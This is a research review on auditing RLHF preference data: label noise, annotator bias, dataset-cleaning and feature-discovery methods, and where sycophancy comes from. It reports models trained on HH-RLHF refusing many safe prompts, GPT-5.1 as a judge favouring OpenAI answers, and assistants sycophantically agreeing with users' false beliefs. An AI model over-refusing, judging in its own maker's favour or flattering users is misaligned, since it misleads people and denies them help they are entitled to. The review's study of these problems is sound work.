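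### Errors that more labels don't remove

Random errors cancel out in a large dataset. If annotators are equally likely to choose answer A or B, the share choosing A among n independent labels typically differs from 50% by √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 labels and 0.5 points for 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of the labels come from annotators whose circumstances make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The expected share rises to 50 + 0.2 × 15 = 53%, and collecting more labels does not change it. Random error hides the three-point shift in a sample of 100 labels, but in a sample of 10,000 the shift is six times the typical random error and looks like a well-established preference for A. Training can then magnify the shift, because it widens the reward gap by 0.12, which at β = 0.1 can multiply the odds of A by about 3.3.

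Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) chose the figures of a fifth and 15 points for illustration in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose that distressing work could cause such a shift. Annotators who spend long periods with violent or upsetting material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical help. Annotators at one vendor often share the same schedule and material, so their judgements might shift together. If they do, measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal the shift. Correlated judgements also carry less information. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

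The proposal leads to five predictions:

- Annotators' preference for unconditionally comforting answers grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
- Affected models show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer more comfort relative to advice and referrals.
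- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models more often respond with support than with a formulaic refusal.

So far there is no evidence from deployed models that any of this happens. Psychological strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little direct evidence about people who rank answers. Only developers and their vendors have the records needed to test the first prediction. Outsiders can look for the predicted style in models' answers, but guidelines that ask for warmth could produce it too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study comparing three training stages of the open model Tülu 3 on 200 prompts. It would show whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but it could not establish the cause. A more direct test would have annotators judge the same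 pairs of answers under neutral and stressful conditions, which would require ethical review.

AI use among annotators is a better-documented source of shared bias. If many annotators consult the same chatbot, as some of the OpenAI contractors in Cox's reporting may have done, its preferences are repeated across their choices, and they agree with each other more often. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. Measures such as disabling copy and paste reduce this use but don't eliminate it.

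When an annotator only chooses between A and B, there is no text to check for signs of AI use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines how annotators' choices relate to each other after accounting for a language model's choices on the same items. Two people who copy a chatbot will agree often, but only because both follow it, while two people who do the work will also tend to agree on some of the items where the chatbot chose differently. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets, but the developer needs labels from a suitable model to use it.

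Even permitted AI assistance can change the labels. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Models scored much higher when tested against these labels, so a developer could mistake the effect for an improvement in the model.

### Finding and repairing bad labels

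Developers who check a reward model's accuracy, the usual measure of its quality, may not notice bad labels. Wu deliberately swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some HH-RLHF pairs before training. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, falling by half when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Errors in close comparisons did the most harm, and annotators are likely to be least certain about these pairs.

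Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to clean this dataset in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They checked the human label on each pair against eight publicly available reward models. No model agreed with the label in 7% of pairs, and only one to three did in another 19%. Three people then judged a sample of 160 pairs afresh, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad".

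The researchers examined the pairs in which all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, and attributed 64% of these cases to plain mistakes. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog over one that recommends a bed and toys. The other sources of unreliability were highly subjective questions, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, and pairs in which both answers were harmful or both were wrong or irrelevant.

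Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that no model supported. In the harmlessness data, they also removed pairs in which only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. They called the resulting dataset HH-Clean. They then used DPO to train one copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on HH-Clean. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the HH-Clean model's answer to be at least as good as the other model's 77% of the time.

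The result is promising, but AI models both chose the corrections and judged the outcome, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the reward models share with GPT-4o. The cleaning also removed 31% of the harmlessness pairs, probably including some on which people reasonably disagree.

A later comparison suggests that the same method can fail on other data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. Removing pairs when most of six reward models disagreed with the label gave the highest average score on all four datasets. Flipping those labels instead was much riskier, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it lowered the score from 6.3 without cleaning to 3.2. In flagged pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the researchers found many vague or empty prompts, which flipping the label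 can't fix.

The results were different when all six models rejected a label. On the Anthropic data, flipping these labels raised the score from 6.0 to 6.8, which fits the earlier success of HH-Clean. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score fell to about 3.2 whether the researchers flipped or removed the pairs. Yeh and Li point out that nobody has a verified set of correct labels for such data, so they couldn't measure how many good labels each method discarded.

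Without such a set, estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are noisy in HH-RLHF but only 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. If chance had flipped 39% of the HH-RLHF labels, no model could predict more than 61% of them, yet the model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original data predicted 72%. Much of this "noise" must therefore follow a pattern, perhaps because the annotators used a different standard of helpfulness from the one behind the estimate.

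*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a narrower search, for similar records in HH-RLHF whose labels contradict each other. The search confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the pairs checked and identified 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the full training set. Some of these labels look suspicious only when compared with similar records that have the opposite preference. Filters that score one record at a time missed over 99% of this group. Voting by reward models also evaluates each record separately, so it may miss such cases too. If the developer has kept annotators' identities, an auditor can check whether one person gave both labels, which suggests an unstable judgement, or whether two people disagreed.

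## How can an auditor find out what a preference dataset rewards?

Annotators can label honestly and consistently and still reward a proxy feature such as length. This pattern is visible only across many pairs. Early auditors looked for such patterns by reading a sample of answers and sorting them into categories. Newer methods find candidate patterns automatically, then measure how well each one predicts the labels.

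### Reading and sorting

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset largely by hand. For the dataset's harmlessness portion, annotators tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two replies. The other reply was labeled "chosen".

The researchers read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then sorted about 4,200 chosen answers, a tenth of the harmlessness portion. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers call this an "illusion of choice" because many annotators never had a good answer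 to choose.

To find out what a model learns from such data, the researchers used DPO to train three older models that had no extensive safety training. One of them, GPT-2 Large, refused almost nothing after training on the helpfulness portion alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe test prompts but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%, often in sentences about not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably counted some failures to understand the question as refusals. Annotators had chosen responses with this kind of failure.

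Refusals also depended on whom the prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness portion, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness portion. The trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. But refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change may reflect weaker safety training. The filter did not reduce refusals of safe prompts for Pythia, another of the models.

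Only one researcher sorted each conversation by hand. A more basic limit is that the categories cover only the chosen answers. If 44.5% of the rejected answers were also failures, the labels would neither reward nor punish failure.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of reading to whole datasets. They drew up seven categories of human values from journals in philosophy and related fields, and five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. The team then trained a small language model on these labels and used it to classify all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its classifications and judged 84% correct. In the hand-labelled texts, the most common value was information seeking (37%), followed by wisdom and knowledge (31%). The category covering justice, human rights and animal rights was the least common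 (3%).

These percentages describe what the conversations are about. They don't show that annotators reward knowledge over justice, because the team classified both chosen and rejected conversations. The model also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each text, and both texts in a pair begin with the same prompt. If a user asks how to cook squash, both texts may be classified as information seeking, whichever answer the annotator chose. To find out what the labels reward, an auditor has to compare the two answers in each pair and examine how their differences relate to the annotator's choice.

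### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for doing this without deciding in advance which features to look for. The method, WIMHF for short, starts from the way a preference dataset comes into being:

P(prompt, answers, label) = P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(label | answers, prompt)

A user or annotator writes a prompt, one or more models generate two answers to it, and someone chooses between them. An unwanted pattern can enter at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. For instance, new annotators won't help if the answers are too similar.

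The second factor determines the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the two answers in its pairs. If every answer about sourdough starters recommends throwing the starter away, even annotators who know a lot about baking can't express a preference for saving it through their labels. The third factor determines the expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer people chose. If the answers differ in a feature but the choices don't depend on it, that feature is measurable but not expressed.

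### From text to named features

WIMHF first uses a language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. WIMHF then subtracts the embedding of answer B from that of answer A to get a list that represents how the two answers differ. People can't interpret this list because each number mixes many aspects of the text.

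A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference in a more readable form. This small network converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, sets most of them to zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from the rest. On average, about four features per pair stay active. With so few features, reconstruction is most accurate when each one captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, a negative value means that answer B has more, and zero means that the feature doesn't distinguish them.

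In the sourdough pair from the first section, "gives a specific remedy" might be active with a positive value, because it describes A. "Uses headings and lists", "compliments the user" and "recommends the most cautious option" might be active with negative values, because they describe B.

The features have no names at first. To name a feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strongly active and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. They then gave GPT-5-mini each description with 300 pairs that had not been used to write it, and asked which answer in each pair fitted the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these decisions and the feature's values. The researchers kept the best description for each feature and dropped the feature if the correlation was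 not statistically significant.

This check removes wrong feature names more reliably than imprecise ones. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a name that barely passes captures little of what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues therefore recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

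None of the steps so far require labels, so a developer can run them on freshly generated answers and find out what the dataset will be able to measure before paying anyone to label it.

### From features to win rates

The last step estimates how each feature relates to the choice, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

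Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α is a constant. The sign of β shows whether the feature is associated with winning (positive) or losing (negative), and the sign of γ does the same for length. Annotators often prefer longer answers, so without ℓ, anything that makes an answer longer, such as an extra example, could look like something they prefer for its own sake. The length control is optional, and an auditor who wants to know whether the dataset rewards length should leave it out.

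Because β is hard to interpret, WIMHF also reports a change in win rate. This is how much the predicted chance of choosing A changes when z goes from 0 (B has more of the feature) to 1 (A has more), with the length difference held fixed.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, exactly one answer in each pair refuses the request, and the refusal wins 345 times. The example ignores length and assumes that the refusing answer is equally often A and B. A wins 34.5% of the time when it refuses and 65.5% of the time when B refuses, so refusing lowers A's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the formula, α is 0.64 and β is −1.28, so refusing multiplies the odds of winning by about 0.28.

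In this example, "−31 points" is the win rate of refusals minus the win rate of the answers competing against them. That gap is twice the distance from 50%, so refusals still win more than a third of the time, rather than the 19% you would get by subtracting 31 from 50.

### What the datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method is therefore unsuitable for testing whether annotators reward correct answers. The table shows some of the results and the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

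| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
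| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, was against refusals. Some refusals deserve to lose because the request was harmless, but when the researchers read the pairs with the largest values, they found users choosing answers that complied with toxic requests over answers that correctly refused them. Answers that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions also had a 14-point disadvantage, which persisted after the researchers removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal.

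By contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to reject answers that went along with harmful requests. To compare datasets directly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini label the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena users liked an informal tone, whereas PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often combine several such datasets in training, which gives the model contradictory signals, and the labels don't indicate when each one applies.

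A dataset's labels also depend on which answers the annotators had to choose from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to reflect diverse values. These answers differed in substance, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of attitude. An auditor who read only the shared instruction would miss this difference and expect models to learn similar things from the two datasets.

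An expressed preference is an average, so it can hide disagreement. In the Community Alignment dataset, which records who gave each label, the most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bullet points. Annotators as a whole strongly preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Training on the pooled labels would serve this minority badly, even if everyone had answered carefully.

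### How much the features leave out

A list of named features is useful only if it accounts for a good part of the choices. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across five datasets, the named features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

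The average hides large differences between datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Even if an auditor finds nothing alarming among the HH-RLHF features, most of what a reward model learns from that dataset remains unexplained.

Some of the missing signal may come from combinations of features. WIMHF estimates each feature's effect separately, but a refusal may be welcome after a dangerous request but annoying after a harmless one. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. When they added four measurements (length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer), the best model reached 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect by itself, and they concluded that interactions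 between the measurements influenced what the models learned.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote. An AI judge matched at least one of the four active features to the explanation in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Wu's experiment showed that people readily justify choices they never made, so this result is better evidence that the features describe differences people notice than that those differences drove the choices.

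### Why a feature may not be the reason

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Judging from the pairs, annotators probably rejected these answers for being beside the point. The model had been told to express diverse values, and it brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

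An invented example shows how this can produce the same figure. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only one of the two answers mentions sustainability. In 900 of them the topic is irrelevant to the question, and the answer that mentions it wins 270 times (30%). In the other 100 the user asked about the environment, and that answer wins 60 times (60%). Overall it wins 330 times out of 1,000, which corresponds to a change of −34 points, but where the topic is relevant the change is +20 points. An auditor can check for this by splitting the pairs by whether the topic is relevant to the prompt and running the regression on each group. If the sign differs between the groups, relevance is a more likely explanation than dislike of the topic.

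Splitting the data can test only explanations the auditor has thought of, and the answers may still differ in other ways. To show that a feature itself changes the choice, the auditor has to vary it while keeping the rest of the answer fixed, as in the tests on reward models described later.

But a correlation can do harm even if it doesn't reflect the annotators' reasons. A reward model trained on Community Alignment may learn to score answers lower when they mention sustainability. It could then penalise such mentions in an answer about insulating a house. Knowing that the dataset contains this pattern is useful to the developer, who can correct it by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

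*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the same problem by checking inferred reasons with the people who made the choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and a standard preference model treats both reasons as equally plausible. In the paper's method, a language model lists plausible reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions. After each choice, the person sees a plain-language statement of the preferences the system has inferred and can correct it.

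In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the preference model to these dimensions improved its predictions of further choices. People's corrections could improve the predictions again. The method is less developed for answers from language models, where the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. An auditor of an existing dataset usually can't contact the annotators, so the method is more useful to developers still collecting labels.

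### Flipping labels as a repair

Because each pair has a value for each feature, an auditor can trace a pattern to particular records. Movva and colleagues used this to repair the Chatbot Arena data. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They then trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public set of tests for reward models.

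The model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After the researchers flipped 1,000 labels, accuracy rose to 46.2%, while performance on the other tests, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

Flipping labels had worked much less reliably for Yeh and Li, who found that it could severely damage a dataset when they used votes by reward models to decide which labels to flip. An auditor can tell from those votes that a label is unusual, but not why. A named feature gives the auditor a reason for the change, which they can check by reading the pairs and reject before altering anything.

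However, the repair replaces the users' choices with the auditor's judgement. The users of Chatbot Arena did prefer the answers that complied, so flipping their labels corrects the dataset for a purpose they didn't share. Flipping is also riskier further down the ranking, where the feature is weaker and more of the refusals may be unnecessary. A developer who flips too many labels could end up with a model that refuses many safe requests, as Chehbouni and colleagues found with models trained on HH-RLHF. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained with them would behave. The repaired model also still got most of the safety questions wrong, scoring 46.2%.

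The same labels also affect model rankings, because Chatbot Arena bases its public leaderboard on users' votes. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Asking a language model for the rules

An auditor can also have a language model read the pairs and propose explanations in words. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process and looks for a list of principles that would reproduce existing judgements.

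The algorithm has five steps. A language model examines individual pairs with their labels and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, deciding for each pair which answer the principle favours or whether it is irrelevant. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the labels, and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

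The researchers tested the resulting list of principles by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model's choices matched the original labels on pairs that weren't used to write the list. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, the list made little difference because GPT-4o already matched most of the labels without it. So the researchers reversed every label. GPT-4o then matched only 27% of them without a list, but 66% with a list derived from 65 reversed pairs. The test is therefore most informative when a dataset rewards something unusual, because a high score is weak evidence for the principles if the language model would have made mostly the same choices without them.

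The researchers also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 pairs. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 18% of PRISM pairs, but predicted 72% of the choices in those pairs. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers applied to 97% and predicted 58%. As with WIMHF, annotators may never have thought of such a principle. The researchers also note that several different lists of principles can explain the same data equally well.

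Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest features per dataset. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, against 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 and 21 were significant. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce general principles, such as answering directly and with specifics, and missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. Still, each method found something the other did not, and on PKU-SafeRLHF Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint regression, with eight significant features to WIMHF's four.

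An auditor may already know which features to worry about. *Feedback Forensics*, a free toolkit by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), checks a dataset against a fixed list of traits, such as confidence, politeness and the use of examples. Users can add their own traits or generate new ones with Inverse Constitutional AI. For each pair and trait, an AI judge decides which answer shows the trait more. The toolkit then calculates:

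strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the annotators' choices agree, beyond chance, with choices based on the trait alone. Because chance agreement here is 50%, κ equals twice the observed agreement minus 1.

Strength is κ multiplied by relevance, so it favours common traits. In the invented refusal example, refusals won 34.5% of their pairs, so κ is 2 × 0.345 − 1 = −0.31, the same figure as the change in win rate. If refusals separate the answers in 16% of a dataset's pairs, the strength is only −0.05. Findeis and colleagues also measured −0.05 for refusals on a sample of Chatbot Arena, much smaller in magnitude than the strengths for structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). An auditor who read only the strength column could overlook what WIMHF identified as the site's strongest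 preference. For rare but dangerous behaviour, κ and relevance are more informative separately.

An auditor can also use the toolkit to measure the traits of finished models and compare them with the traits a dataset rewards. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model while a different, experimental version was on Chatbot Arena. Given the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose in nearly every pair (a strength of 0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). Arena voters tend to reward long, well-formatted answers. This match doesn't establish how Meta trained the experimental version, but an auditor can use it to decide what to ask.

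### Where human and AI judges differ

Developers who replace annotators with AI judges may change what their data rewards. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. Findeis and colleagues found that they all favoured similar traits, but to different degrees. The preference for verbose answers had a strength of about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, the figures were about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.29. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, an AI judge would reproduce the annotators' biases in a slightly stronger form.

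In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for differences without a fixed list. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM and had three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) choose between the answers in each pair. As in WIMHF, they then used a sparse autoencoder, but they trained a single one on all the data because the same models had judged every pair. Of its 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed the check.

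People and models agreed on roughly 70% of pairs. The models favoured refusals more than people did. For answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests, the change in win rate was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. Less expectedly, all three models tended to prefer answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to reject them. The models also had a stronger preference than people for answers that emphasised emotions and empathy over personal growth and resilience.

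As a judge, GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this gap may come from how it judges refusals rather than from favouritism towards OpenAI's models. The feature for handling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't.

The named features gave an incomplete account of the judges too, predicting the models' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. When Wedgwood and colleagues instead used features extracted from a network trained to predict those choices, the AUC rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of these 32 features had a description that passed the check.

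The gap between people and models was much wider on specialised questions. The researchers had GPT-5.1 choose between comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics, where the label records which comment users rated more highly. GPT-5.1 agreed with the users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance, so random error can't explain the disagreement. On the legal forum, users tended to favour advice to act on one's own, such as by filing lawsuits or using surveillance equipment, while GPT-5.1 preferred answers that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures. Users also rated automated comments that pointed to outside resources highly, but GPT-5.1 marked them down. On the academic forum, GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal comments than users did.

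## Where does excessive agreement with users come from?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should have corrected or questioned them. Suppose someone writes that antibiotics will shorten their cold and asks how many leftover pills to take. A sycophantic answer suggests a dose, while a good one explains that antibiotics don't affect the viruses that cause colds. If the user had written that antibiotics are useless against colds, agreeing would have been correct. An auditor therefore has to check whether the user was right, because counting how often a model agrees doesn't measure sycophancy.

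Sycophancy can enter training when annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, when an AI judge's rubric rewards such answers, or when several reward signals favour them in combination though none does alone.

### The older explanation

The usual explanation is that people like to hear they are right, so their labels reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gathered the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all behaved sycophantically. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave a poem or an argument more praise if the user claimed to have written it.

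To find out whether preference labels could be responsible for excessive agreement, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. The comparison covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted annotators' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favored truthful answers. The regression estimated a single effect for agreement across all pairs, so it couldn't distinguish agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

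A second experiment tested responses to false beliefs. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The percentages therefore don't describe ordinary use, but they show that the reward model could rate a well-written falsehood above an accurate correction.

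The effects of training were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. The researchers also used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured.

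### When a bias in the labels changes behaviour

A reward model can favour both truth and agreement, so an auditor needs to know which it rewards more when they conflict. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and compare the average reward of answers that agree with that of answers that correct the user. They show that a small amount of training makes the model agree more often if the agreeing answers have the higher average, and less often if the correcting answers do. Only labelled pairs with one answer of each type can create a difference in reward between the two types, and a large dataset may contain few such pairs.

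Counting whether agreement or correction wins more often isn't enough to predict which one training will encourage. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but to the tenth, an exceptionally clear correction, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of +0.41 and a 1% win rate to a gap of −4.60. The average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so light training would make the model correct the user more often.

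The more heavily a model is trained on a reward signal, the more its behavior depends on the highest-scoring answers. Heavy training can therefore increase sycophancy if a few answers that agree with the user score extremely high, even if corrections score better on average. If the starting model almost always corrects a particular mistake, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement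 and decreased on the others. A developer can run the same check on a reward model before training with it.

The researchers also suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they are judging answers to their own questions, as users of Chatbot Arena do. If a question rests on a misconception, the person who asked it may believe the misconception and prefer the answer that confirms it. If so, labels from other people should be less biased. The researchers did not test this, but a developer could do so by having new annotators relabel a sample of answer pairs.

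### Checking whether the user was right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the labels with a grader that takes the truth of the user's claims into account. A language model first sorts each claim into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates how the answer treats the claim on a seven-point agreeability scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If the answer fails to challenge a claim that called for correction, the grader flags it as inappropriate agreement.

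Three of the researchers judged 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). It also matched expert labels on 92.9% of another 99 answers. In all 24 disagreements with the researchers, the grader flagged an answer they considered acceptable, so its absolute rates are probably too high. Comparisons between chosen and rejected answers are more reliable, provided the grader over-flags both to the same extent.

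The team applied the grader to conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user made at least one claim. Each dataset's gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The table shows the overall figures in percentages and the gaps in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
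|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Overall gap** | **+10.6** | **+8.6** | **+1.5** |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap for invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

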